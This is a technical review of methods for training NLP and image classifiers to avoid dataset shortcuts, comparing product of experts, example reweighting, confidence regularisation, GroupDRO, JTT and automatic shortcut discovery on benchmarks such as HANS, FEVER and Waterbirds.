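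Later runs confirm the FEVER result better than the HANS one. In *Guide the Learner*, Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023) ran the published code six times per method. Joint training reached 64.28% on the symmetric FEVER test, against 56.51% for ordinary training. On HANS it reached 63.63%, against 62.85%, a gap much smaller than the spread between runs. The two-stage product improved more on HANS. Xiong and colleagues report 68.1% for it before calibration, against 61.2% for ordinary training.

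Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tested whether training a model to avoid one shortcut helps it avoid another. They used HANS and a "hard" part of MNLI, made up of the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

| BERT, trained on MNLI | Hard MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.55 | 61.88 |
| Product with a hypothesis-only model | 79.23 | 60.43 |
| Product with an overlap model | 77.90 | 66.31 |
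| Product with both | 78.61 | 68.04 |

Each biased model helped mainly against its own shortcut, and the hypothesis-only model did not improve results on HANS. To address both shortcuts, the researchers multiplied the main model's probabilities by those of both biased models, which kept most of each gain. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) still uses this product as its training step and also draws on several biased models.

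The method also helped on tests that were not built around the known shortcuts. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on ten datasets from other sources, excluding MNLI, whose shortcuts are similar to SNLI's. The product of experts improved accuracy on all ten by 0.2 to 3.8 points, but the researchers had used development data from each dataset to tune the biased model's influence.

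### Aligned examples that stop teaching

Clark and colleagues point out that their own method effectively shrinks the training set. When the biased model already predicts an example well, the combined prediction is mostly right, so the main model doesn't need to solve the example. In the earlier calculation, 100 examples exert a total force of 50 under ordinary training and 18 under the product, and half of that 18 comes from the 10 conflicting examples. The small gradient on aligned examples cancels the shortcut, but it also weakens everything else the main model could learn from them. Clark and colleagues write that training would ideally block the shortcut and still require the main model to solve these examples by other means. They suspect that this would require control over how the model solves each one.

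Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, measured how much useful material could be lost by discarding examples that a biased model classifies correctly. They took the examples that both a biased model and an ordinarily trained BERT-base classified correctly, and deleted one word at a time to see which words each model relied on. In one MNLI example, the biased model relied mostly on "never" in the hypothesis, while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and the phrase "never worked". They used two annotators' judgments of 1,000 examples in total to set a threshold for calling the models' evidence different. By that threshold, the evidence differed in about 32% of the MNLI examples. On FEVER, the share was about a third with a claim-only biased model and close to half with a very small BERT as the biased model.

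They conclude that down-weighting all these examples wastes training data. The measurement supports a weaker claim because, as they acknowledge, the different evidence the main model uses may be another shortcut.

Modarressi and colleagues turned the finding into a training method. For each example they compute how strongly each word influences each model, and measure the similarity of the two patterns on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss then mixes the product with ordinary training:

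L = s · L_product + α (1 − s) · L_ordinary

Here s is the similarity, adjusted according to how well the ensemble predicts the example, and α is a constant. When the two models rely on the same words, the product dominates and the example has less influence on training. When they rely on different words, the main model learns from the example almost as it would in ordinary training. This lets the main model learn from some aligned examples again, but it doesn't force the model to find another way to predict the label on those where it follows the shortcut.

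In six runs with BERT-base and a very small BERT as the biased model, the plain product scored 68.04% on HANS and 81.10% on MNLI. Adding a fixed share of the ordinary loss to every example raised MNLI to 83.34% but lowered HANS to 66.56%. Mixing by similarity raised MNLI by 1.7 points over the plain product, to 82.81%, without lowering HANS (68.06%). On FEVER's symmetric test, with a claim-only biased model, mixing by similarity scored 66.97% and the fixed share 65.18%, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. Adding back the ordinary loss in any form therefore recovers most of the accuracy lost on MNLI, and there is still little evidence that word-level similarity is the right way to choose which examples receive it.

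## Down-weighting and softening the examples a biased model predicts

A biased model is also useful outside an ensemble. Reweighting uses its output to set how much each training example counts, and confidence regularisation uses it to set how confident the main model should become on each example.

### Weights from the biased model

Let b_y be the probability that the biased model gives the correct label, and p_y the main model's. In the version that Clark and colleagues compared with their ensembles, the loss on one example is

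L = −(1 − b_y) log p_y

An example counts a tenth as much as in ordinary training if the biased model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and nine tenths as much if that probability is 0.1.

The weights change which predictions minimise the loss. Write P(c | x) for the actual probability of label c given input x in the training data, and w_c for the weight an example gets when its label is c. The best prediction is then no longer P(c | x) but

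p_c ∝ P(c | x) · w_c

Xiong and colleagues point out that training with weights of 1/b_c therefore has the same optimum as the product of experts, P(c | x)/b_c. Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Nuisances via Negativa* that these weights, multiplied by the class frequency, make the label and the shortcut independent in the weighted training set. For instance, if the shortcut is right on 90 of 100 examples, the 90 aligned examples get a total weight of 90/0.9 = 100 and the 10 conflicting ones get 10/0.1 = 100.

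The more common weights, 1 − b_c, have the optimum P(c | x)(1 − b_c). With two classes, this gives the same prediction as the product of experts, because 1 − b_1 equals b_2. With three classes, the correction is too weak. Suppose the shortcut makes one label 80% likely and the rest of the input is uninformative. With the product of experts, the main model would assign each label a probability of one third, but with weights of 1 − b it assigns 47% to the shortcut's label. The gap is larger when the shortcut rules a class out, as in Clark and colleagues' Excluder test. There, the optimum under these weights assigns the ruled-out class 5.5% instead of one third, so more data or longer training would not have fixed the error.

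Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use a sharper version, debiased focal loss, which weights each example by (1 − b_y)^γ, with γ = 2 in all their experiments. With two classes and an accurate biased model, squaring overcorrects. In the 90-to-10 case, the aligned examples get a total weight of 90 × 0.01 = 0.9 and the conflicting ones get 10 × 0.81 = 8.1, so the shortcut is wrong for 90% of the weighted data.

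### The need for conflicting examples

Like the product of experts, reweighting fails if the shortcut is right on every training example. All the weights then approach zero together, and scaling them back up would only restore ordinary training. Clark and colleagues conclude that reweighting needs at least a small number of examples without the bias.

Having very few examples that conflict with the shortcut is still a problem. Suppose 10 of 10,000 examples conflict with it and the biased model gives the shortcut's label a probability of 0.999. Those 10 examples then have half the total weight. A standard measure of effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is about 40, so the weighted loss is roughly as noisy as an average over 40 examples.

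Relaxing the weights during training can recover some of the lost data. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, raise the biased model's probabilities to a power α, renormalise them, and lower α steadily from 1 to a chosen minimum. At α = 0 the probabilities are uniform and every example counts equally. They tested this with BERT-base and a biased model built without a description of the shortcut. With a minimum of 0.8, the product of experts rose from 80.7% to 81.9% on MNLI but fell from 68.5% to 66.8% on HANS. When they applied the schedule to reweighting on QQP, scores on PAWS fell as the minimum fell, and at zero they returned to the level of ordinary training, so BERT can evidently still learn the shortcut late in training.

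### Softened targets

Confidence regularisation, which *Mind the Trade-off* introduced, keeps every example at full weight and changes the target instead. It has three steps:

1. Train a teacher on all the data in the ordinary way. It has the same architecture as the main model and is separate from the biased model.
2. Soften the teacher's probabilities on each example, more strongly the better the biased model predicts that example.
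3. Train the main model to reproduce the softened probabilities, a procedure known as distillation.

With t_c for the teacher's probability of label c and β for the biased model's probability of the correct label, the softened target and the loss are

s_c = t_c^(1−β) / Σ_k t_k^(1−β)

L = −Σ_c s_c log p_c

With two classes and a teacher that is 95% confident, β = 0.9 gives 0.95^0.1 = 0.995 and 0.05^0.1 = 0.741, so the target is 0.995/(0.995 + 0.741) ≈ 0.57. For β = 0.1, the target is about 0.93. The main model therefore learns to be nearly undecided on examples where the shortcut already gives the answer and almost as confident as the teacher on the rest.

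Softening never changes which label the teacher ranks highest, so an aligned example that the teacher gets right still teaches the main model the right answer, whereas the product of experts can leave it with almost nothing to learn. But keeping the top label also limits the correction. With the same 90 aligned and 10 conflicting examples, and a teacher that gives every correct label 0.95, a main model that could see only the shortcut would learn to give the shortcut's label its average target, 0.9 × 0.57 + 0.1 × 0.07 ≈ 0.52. It would still follow the shortcut, though with almost no confidence in it.

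The correct label enters the loss only through β. If the teacher relies on the shortcut for an example where the shortcut predicts the wrong label, β is low and the main model is trained on the teacher's mistaken prediction almost unchanged.

The method has no hyperparameters of its own, which is useful because most out-of-distribution tests come without development data for tuning. However, it requires training an additional model. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) also notes that the method is hard to train end to end because it needs a teacher that has already been trained.

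### Does softening avoid the usual loss of accuracy?

*Mind the Trade-off* claims that confidence regularisation improves out-of-distribution accuracy while maintaining in-distribution accuracy. The table gives its 2020 results for BERT-base, averaged over five runs. The biased model used word overlap for MNLI and the claim alone for FEVER.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
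| Ordinary | 84.3 | 61.1 | 85.8 | 57.9 |
| Product of experts | 82.8 | 69.2 | 83.3 | 61.7 |
| Learned mixin | 84.0 | 64.9 | 83.1 | 60.4 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.3 | 69.1 | 86.4 | 60.5 |

The claim holds on both datasets. On HANS, confidence regularisation matched the gain from product of experts and varied less between runs (1.2 points against 2.6). On symmetric FEVER, it gained less than product of experts on the version of the test in the table but slightly more on a second version (66.2% against 65.5%). With a hypothesis-only biased model, confidence regularisation raised accuracy on the hard part of MNLI from 76.8% to 78.3%, while product of experts reached 79.8%.

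The claim fails on QQP, where the paper itself reports a loss.

| Training | QQP duplicates | QQP non-duplicates | PAWS duplicates | PAWS non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| Product of experts | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Learned mixin | 77.5 | 91.9 | 69.7 | 51.7 |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 |

Confidence regularisation lost 3.4 points on QQP duplicates and gained 10 on PAWS non-duplicates. The product of experts lost 7.6 and gained 40, so it gained more robustness per point lost. Neither model does well on PAWS. The confidence-regularised model still labels four in five non-duplicates as duplicates, and the product of experts now misses more than a quarter of the real duplicates.

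The likely reason is that the shortcut is so strong in QQP. The biased model gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of QQP examples, compared with 12% of MNLI examples. Most of the softened targets in QQP are therefore close to uniform and carry little information. With 2,500 PAWS pairs added to the training set, confidence regularisation reached 77.05% on the remaining PAWS pairs, against 71.63% for ordinary training on the same data. Like reweighting, the method works better when the training set includes examples that contradict the shortcut.

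Part of the HANS gain also comes from distillation itself, without the biased model. Distilling the teacher without softening raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 64.4%, which is 3.3 of the 8 points. Weighting each example by the softened probability of its correct label, without distillation, gave 65.3% on HANS and 84.7% on MNLI.

A model can keep its MNLI score and still get worse on other datasets. Utama and colleagues used confidence regularisation to reduce a BERT model's reliance on word overlap, then tested it on four other inference datasets. The changes were small, with gains of 1.2 points on SICK and 1.4 on SciTail, and losses of 0.5 on RTE and 0.6 on the GLUE diagnostic set. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest a possible cause of such losses. Their image classifiers relied more on backgrounds than on watermarks, and they infer that removing a weak shortcut may push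 a model towards a stronger one.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on a spurious feature and its in-distribution test loss, since the feature helps to predict the label in that distribution. *Mind the Trade-off* shows this in practice. When the biased model was added back to a main model trained with a product of experts, MNLI accuracy recovered but HANS performance became poor again. Confidence regularisation can partly avoid the trade-off because accuracy depends only on the top-ranked label, so a model can become much less sure of the shortcut's answer and still give it.

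### Training on the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) needs a group label for every training example instead of a biased model. Methods must use some such information beyond the inputs and labels to guarantee robustness. Puli and colleagues prove that any learning algorithm given only inputs and labels from one training distribution will, on some problems, do no better than chance on some test distribution, even though a robust predictor with 90% accuracy exists. Their proof constructs two problems that have identical training data but require opposite rules.

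*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* sets the objective as

min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss on the training examples in group g. The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group. At each step it computes the loss on examples from a group, multiplies that group's weight by the exponential of the loss times a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to one. It then updates the model with a gradient scaled by q_g. Groups with high losses gain weight until the model improves on them. This adds less than 5% to the running time.

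Du and colleagues mention that some papers use "worst-group loss minimization" as another name for reweighting, but the two methods can give quite different results. The next table compares GroupDRO with fixed weights that make every group count equally, using 2019 experiments with ResNet-50 on images and BERT on MNLI. It gives worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy second. CelebA consists of celebrity photographs in which gender predicts hair colour, and the MNLI groups combine the label with the presence of a negation word.

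| Dataset | Ordinary | Fixed group weights | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 / 97.0 | 88.0 / 95.1 | 91.4 / 93.5 |
| CelebA | 47.8 / 94.9 | 83.3 / 92.9 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
| MNLI | 66.4 / 82.8 | 64.8 / 81.2 | 77.7 / 81.4 |

Fixed weights correct for a group's size but not for how hard the group is to fit. If the loss is convex, some set of fixed weights leads to the GroupDRO solution, but finding those weights requires solving the GroupDRO problem first. Such weights may not exist for neural networks, because their losses are non-convex.

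### Networks that fit every training example

These gains depend on stopping the network from fitting its training data perfectly. Once the loss is near zero on every example, it is near zero in every group, so focusing on the worst group or reweighting examples makes no difference. The worst-group accuracies below are from the same 2019 paper, with ordinary training first and GroupDRO second.

| Dataset | Standard settings | Strong ℓ2 penalty | Early stopping |
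|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 / 76.9 | 21.3 / 84.6 | 6.7 / 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 / 41.1 | 37.8 / 86.7 | 25.0 / 88.3 |
| MNLI | 65.7 / 66.4 | – | 66.0 / 77.7 |

With standard settings, ordinary training and GroupDRO both reached at least 99% training accuracy on every group, and GroupDRO helped only on Waterbirds. An ℓ2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, kept the image models from fitting every training example when it was 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength. Stopping training early had the same effect. GroupDRO then improved sharply, but ordinary training got worse on the image datasets, because a network that can't fit every example misclassifies the rare ones first. For BERT, early stopping helped but stronger penalties didn't.

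Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, explain why example weights stop affecting the classifier, using logistic regression with enough features to separate the training data. An example's margin m is its score in favour of the correct label. For large margins, its weighted loss is about w·e^(−m), which equals e^(−(m − log w)), so a weight of 100 is equivalent to lowering the margin by 4.6. Training increases the margins without limit, so this fixed shift eventually becomes negligible. Weighted and unweighted training therefore converge to the same classifier, the one that maximises the smallest margin relative to the size of its parameters.

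That classifier tends to use the shortcut because it then has fewer examples to memorise, and memorising takes larger parameters. If the shortcut fails on 5 of every 100 training examples and the noisier task feature fails on 16, a model that uses the shortcut has to memorise 5 examples instead of 16. In Sagawa and colleagues' simulations, larger models did worse on the worst group only when the shortcut was common enough and clean enough relative to the task feature.

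The same pattern appeared on images when examples were weighted inversely to group size. On CelebA, the narrowest ResNet-10 had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit all the training data exceeded 60%, although their average error was lower. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extends the theory to weights that change during training and then settle. The argument also applies to the product of experts, because the biased model's log-probabilities only add a constant to each margin. Confidence regularisation is different, because a target of 0.57 lets the scores settle at a finite value. However, a large network could still memorise the softened targets one by one.

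Discarding examples does work in this setting. Sagawa and colleagues removed CelebA examples at random until all groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on the remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. Discarding an example gives it a weight of zero, which differs from a small positive weight because the network no longer has to fit that example.

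This failure probably affects the BERT results on HANS less, because researchers usually fine-tune BERT for only a few passes over the data, which acts as early stopping.

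## Building a biased model when the shortcut is unknown

Researchers can build a hypothesis-only or word-overlap model only if they already know the shortcut. When they don't, they usually limit a model so that it learns mostly easy patterns, and assume that those patterns are shortcuts. The table lists five ways to do this, what each biased model produces, and how the main model's training uses it.

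| Handicap | Biased model | Its output | Use in training the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | A much smaller network | Class probabilities | Product of experts |
| Data | A copy of the main model, trained on 500 to 2,000 examples | Class probabilities | Product of experts, reweighting or confidence regularisation |
| View | A classifier that sees only the main model's third layer | Class probabilities and a weight for each word | Reweighting, plus noise on the heavily weighted words |
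| Training time | A copy of the main model, stopped early | A list of the training examples it gets wrong | Extra weight on those examples |
| Loss | A copy of the main model, trained with a loss that favours easy examples | Its loss on each example | Reweighting |

### Limiting capacity

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, fine-tuned a very small BERT on all of MNLI. It had two layers and about 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million in BERT-base. It scored 67%, compared with 84% for BERT-base. They then froze the small model and trained BERT-base with it in a product of experts.

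The small model learned the known shortcuts. On HANS it scored 99.8% on entailed pairs and 0.4% on non-entailed ones. Among 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence, it predicted contradiction for 46%, nearly always when the hypothesis contained a negation word, and entailment for 51%, mostly when the two sentences shared at least five words.

The table gives BERT-base results over six runs. The last row shows Clark and colleagues' product with a hand-built overlap model.

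| Training | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | Hard MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 | 77.0 |
| Product with the small model | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 | 76.5 |
| The same, plus 0.3 times the ordinary loss | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 | 77.6 |
| Product with a known-shortcut model | 83.0 | 64.7 | 71.2 | – |

The product with the small model averaged 68.8% over the two halves of HANS, slightly above the known-shortcut model's 67.9%. But it did not help on hard MNLI, which tests the hypothesis-only shortcut, even though the small model had clearly learned to use negation.

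On FEVER, the small model raised accuracy on the symmetric test from 55.1% to 60.0% but lowered it by 3.6 points on the ordinary development set. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had reached 66.25% on the symmetric test with a claim-only model.

Freezing the small model works badly if it is fairly accurate. In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, Clark and colleagues tried this with stronger small models, and the main model always did poorly, sometimes close to chance. They therefore trained both models together with the loss

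L = L_ensemble + 0.2 · L_small

The second term lowers the loss when the small model learns a simple pattern in place of the large one, which leaves the complex patterns to the large model. To keep the two models from learning the same evidence, the method gives each one a final classifier and fits it to predict the label as well as possible on its own. If both models learned the same evidence, the ensemble would count it twice and become overconfident, so training tends to remove it from one of them.

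| Out-of-distribution test | Ordinary | Mixed capacity | Known shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v2 | 57.7 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| Hard MNLI | 75.6 | 77.6 | 79.8 |
| HANS | 61.0 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
| Animal photos with misleading backgrounds | 78.4 | 80.0 | 87.7 |

The method closed 85% of the gap to the known-shortcut model on VQA-CP, about half on the two inference tests, and only 17% on the animal photos. Part of the VQA-CP gain comes from using the small model at test time to rule out answers it gives almost no probability. Without this step, the VQA-CP score was 66.1%.

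### Limiting data

Utama and colleagues gave the biased model the same architecture as the main model but limited its training data. They first added a code for the label to 30% of MNLI examples and made the code correct in up to 90% of these. BERT soon scored 100% on test examples with a correct code and almost 0% on those with a wrong one.

An early checkpoint of the main model would therefore have learned the shortcut, but it made most predictions with a probability of around 0.4, barely above the one third expected from random guessing. A biased model with such low confidence hardly changes the main model's training. Training for several epochs on a small random sample produced confident predictions. The sample was 2,000 examples for MNLI, with three epochs of training, and 500 examples for QQP, with four epochs. These numbers were chosen without out-of-distribution data, by looking for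 a model that scored 60% to 70% on the remaining training examples and made over 90% of its predictions with a probability above 0.9.

The next table compares known-shortcut models and small-sample models, with BERT-base as the main model. The HANS column gives accuracy, and the PAWS column gives F1 on non-duplicates.

| Training | HANS, known | HANS, unknown | PAWS, known | PAWS, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
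| Ordinary | 61.5 | 61.5 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Reweighting | 69.2 | 68.6 | 51.2 | 69.9 |
| Product of experts | 67.9 | 68.5 | 61.2 | 69.4 |
| Confidence regularisation | 69.1 | 67.7 | 30.9 | 33.1 |

On HANS, not knowing the shortcut lowered the score by at most 1.4 points. Reweighting greatly improved results on PAWS but lowered F1 on ordinary QQP duplicates from 87.9 to 75.7. The paper's FEVER comparison is less reliable because the scores probably come from different versions of the test. It compares a known-shortcut score of 66.2% from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues with an ordinary baseline of 63.1%, but the baseline Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reported was 56.5%.

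A small-sample model can also capture several shortcuts at once. When Utama and colleagues used one with confidence regularisation, accuracy rose on all four of the other inference datasets they tried, by an average of 1.1 points, compared with 0.4 when they used the overlap model.

### Limiting the view

In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) attached a small classifier to the third of BERT-base's twelve layers and used it as the biased model, because BERT's lower layers mainly encode words and syntax. The classifier adds only 0.5 million parameters and trains at the same time as the main model.

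The classifier computes an attention weight for each word, which shows how much its prediction depends on that word. Training adds random noise to the main model's representation of each word in proportion to this weight, so the main model finds it harder to use the same words. Each model also sets the other's example weights:

- The main model's weight is 1 − b_y if the biased classifier gives the correct label a probability b_y above 0.8, and 1 otherwise.
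- The biased classifier's weight is p_y if the main model gives the correct label a probability p_y below 0.5, and 1 otherwise.

Over six runs, HANS accuracy rose from 62.4% to 71.2% while MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 83.2%. Accuracy also rose from 55.1% to 63.8% on FEVER's symmetric test and from 33.5% to 46.5% on PAWS. Ghaddar and colleagues tuned on the out-of-distribution tests, although they used one setting for all three tasks.

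Clark and colleagues had tried layers 3 and 6 of BERT in their mixed-capacity ensembles without success. The difference in results may come from the example weights that Ghaddar and colleagues used to limit their biased classifier. When they removed these weights, HANS accuracy fell to 64.6% and MNLI accuracy to 81.5%. The biased classifier had become too accurate. Its training accuracy on FEVER, for instance, rose from 70.8% to 85.7%, and it down-weighted many more of the main model's examples.

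### Limiting training time

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used an even simpler procedure, known as JTT:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way for T epochs.
2. Put every training example that it misclassifies into an error set E.
3. Train a second model, counting each example in E λ times and every other example once.

The second model's loss is

L = λ Σ_{i∈E} ℓ_i + Σ_{i∉E} ℓ_i

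On Waterbirds they used T = 60 and λ = 100. The error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the rarest group, and these made up 19.1% of the set. That implies an error set of roughly 260 of the 4,795 training images, with more than five times the total weight of all the other images.

The table gives worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy second, for ResNet-50 on images and BERT on text. GroupDRO, unlike JTT, used a group label for every training example.

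| Dataset | Ordinary | JTT | GroupDRO | Worst-group gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 / 97.3 | 86.7 / 93.3 | 91.4 / 93.5 | 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2 / 95.6 | 81.1 / 88.0 | 88.9 / 92.9 | 81% |
| MNLI | 67.9 / 82.4 | 72.6 / 78.6 | 77.7 / 81.4 | 48% |
| CivilComments | 57.4 / 92.6 | 69.3 / 91.1 | 69.9 / 88.9 | 95% |

JTT's result on CivilComments probably has little to do with the shortcut. Toxic comments appeared in the error set at about 8.5 times their usual rate and non-toxic comments at less than a tenth of theirs, whichever demographic group they mentioned. JTT was therefore mostly giving more weight to the rarer label. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that balancing the labels alone does about as well as GroupDRO on this dataset.

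Label imbalance mattered on Waterbirds too. Waterbirds on water were overrepresented in the error set, even though their background matches their label, and removing them from the set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group hardly changed worst-group accuracy (86.0%). JTT thus seems to work by changing the balance of groups, and the choice of images within each group seems to matter little.

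JTT also requires more knowledge of the shortcut than its training procedure suggests, because someone must know the shortcut and label some validation examples to tune the settings. Liu and colleagues chose T, λ and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, below ordinary training in the table. The labelled set can be small. With 119 labelled Waterbirds images, JTT still reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy, though this fell to 76.0% with half as many.

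*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) reduces the tuning to one setting, the share of labels used to train the feature extractor rather than the final classifier. The reported results compare favourably with JTT's when only the validation set has group labels.

### Amplifying what the model learns first

The last handicap uses the loss. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, began by testing when a correlation does harm. They coloured images of handwritten digits so that 99% of the images of each digit had a colour specific to that digit. A network trained on these images to name the digit scored 50.3% on images where colour and digit were unrelated. One trained to name the colour scored 99.97%, so the equally strong correlation with the digit did no harm. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification*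 (2022) describes the same asymmetry. A pneumonia classifier quickly learned which source an X-ray came from, but a classifier trained to identify the source hardly used the diagnosis.

Nam and colleagues concluded that networks adopt a shortcut only when it is easier to learn than the task, and that they then learn it first. Their method trains two networks side by side. The biased one minimises the generalised cross-entropy

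ℓ_GCE = (1 − b_y^q) / q

where b_y is its probability for the correct label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by b_y^q. With q = 0.5, an example with b_y = 0.81 keeps 90% of its ordinary gradient and an example with b_y = 0.04 keeps 20%. The network therefore concentrates on the examples it already gets right, which strengthens its early preference for the shortcut.

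The main model minimises ordinary cross-entropy with the weight

W = ℓ_B / (ℓ_B + ℓ_M)

where ℓ_B = −log b_y and ℓ_M = −log p_y are the two models' losses on the example. If the main model gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, the weight is 0.13 when the biased model gives it 0.9, and 0.77 when the biased model gives it 0.1.

On the coloured digits, the method raised accuracy on images with unrelated colours from 50.3% to 74.0%, compared with 71.3% for GroupDRO, which used the colour labels. With a biased network trained on ordinary cross-entropy instead of the amplified loss, accuracy was 49.9%, so the whole gain depended on the amplification. On CelebA, the method raised accuracy on conflicting examples from 52.5% to 81.2%, close to GroupDRO's 83.4%.

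It did less well in the later comparison by Liu and colleagues, who tuned q for each dataset. Its worst-group accuracy was 78.0% on Waterbirds and 58.8% on CivilComments, where ordinary training reached 57.4%.

### What the weak model gets right

All five handicaps rest on the assumption that an example is of little use if a weak model gets it right. But weak models learn more than the shortcut. Utama and colleagues trained ten small-sample models and tested them on the MNLI examples that a hand-built overlap classifier gets wrong. One model failed to train, and the other nine scored 56% to 59%, well above the 33% expected from guessing. Those nine must have learned other shortcuts or part of the task.

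The word-deletion tests by Amirkhani and Pilehvar give an idea of how much useful material this could affect. The very small BERT and BERT-base were both right on 62% of MNLI validation examples and 67% of FEVER's. They were both right but relied on clearly different words in about a fifth of all MNLI examples and a third of all FEVER examples. The researchers suggest that the high share on FEVER explains why the small model helped less there.

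The label also matters. On FEVER, the two models differed most often on supported claims. On refuted claims, BERT-base relied heavily on the same cues as the biased model. Amirkhani and Pilehvar therefore propose down-weighting supported claims less, but they did not train a model to test this.

Results on reading comprehension are better evidence that a product of experts can discard useful information. On SQuAD, Sanh and colleagues found that training the main model in a product with a very small BERT lowered F1 from 88.7 to 83.1 and raised it on an adversarial version only from 54.0 to 54.9. Adding back some of the ordinary loss raised the scores to 86.5 and 56.8, so the product had evidently removed something useful on both tests.

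### What the weak model gets wrong

Another problem with assuming that a weak model's errors are the most informative examples is that some of them are mislabelled. Suppose a two-class training set has 1,000 examples, the shortcut points to the wrong class in 50 of them, and 2% of the labels are wrong at random. A model that follows the shortcut will disagree with the given label on about 49 correctly labelled conflicting examples and 19 mislabelled aligned ones. Mislabelled examples then make up 28% of its errors, compared with 2% of the data. If only 10 examples conflict with the shortcut, mislabelled examples make up two thirds of the errors, and JTT with λ = 100 would count each of these mislabelled examples 100 times.

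*Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* explains that generalised cross-entropy was designed for noisy labels, because it fits the easy, clean examples first and memorises the mislabelled ones slowly. Learning from Failure uses the same loss to avoid fitting examples that conflict with the shortcut, then gives the unfitted examples more weight. It has no way to separate conflicting examples from mislabelled ones, so it gives more weight to both.

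The product of experts has the same weakness. Sanh and colleagues show that when the biased model is confidently wrong, the main model keeps receiving a gradient even after it classifies the example correctly. On a data map, which plots how a model learns each example, they found that these examples fall in a region with many labelling errors. They did not count the errors or retrain without them. Mathew's reweighting offers some protection because it also down-weights confident mistakes, but it loses some of the conflicting examples too.

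### Too strong or too weak

The biased model must have enough capacity to learn the shortcut but not enough to learn the task, and the range of suitable sizes can be narrow. Sanh and colleagues tried biased models with 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters. As the size increased, the main model's results at first improved on HANS and fell slightly on MNLI. With the largest biased model, the main model scored 97% on non-entailed HANS pairs but 3% on entailed ones and 28% on MNLI, below chance. The biased model had learned so much of the task that the main model learned to avoid correct answers.

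For JTT, a first model that is too strong leaves too few errors. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) notes that the method can fail when the first model overfits the training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava left JTT out of their CivilComments experiments because BERT misclassified only about 3% of the examples, too few for the method to work. Stopping the first model's training too early also hurts, because the errors then carry little information about the shortcut. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and dropped outside that range.

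A weak model's accuracy on its training data doesn't show whether it has learned the shortcut. The 60% to 70% rule worked for three language tasks, but the useful range for other tasks would depend on how much of the task is easy. The proof by Puli and colleagues implies that a method without knowledge of the shortcut must rely on some assumption instead.

### Naming shortcuts automatically

Another option is to find the shortcut automatically and then apply a method that needs a description. Earlier attempts compared several datasets, which requires one without the shortcut, or clustered a model's internal representations, which produces groups with no readable description. The pipeline in *UNMASK*, from 2026, instead writes each candidate as a rule that a computer can run:

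1. A language model reads 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each as a line of code that returns true or false for any input.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in one part of the training data and again in another.
3. GPT-4o edits examples to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label, and a second language model checks the edits. If the classifier's probability for the associated label then drops significantly, the pipeline counts the pattern as a shortcut that the classifier uses.
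4. The rules sort the training examples into groups or supply the features for a biased model.

On MNLI, the pipeline found ten patterns, including three forms of word overlap and negation in the hypothesis. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. One pattern raised the odds of its label tenfold, but neither model used it, so a strong correlation in the data does not prove that a model relies on it. A weighted form of the product of experts built on these patterns raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%, while MNLI accuracy fell by no more than 1.2 points.

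Ravuru and Srivastava raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 59.0% to 71.8% by retraining only its final layer on groups of equal size. An earlier paper had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. The patterns covered all but two of the dataset's eight demographic categories, "male" and "female".

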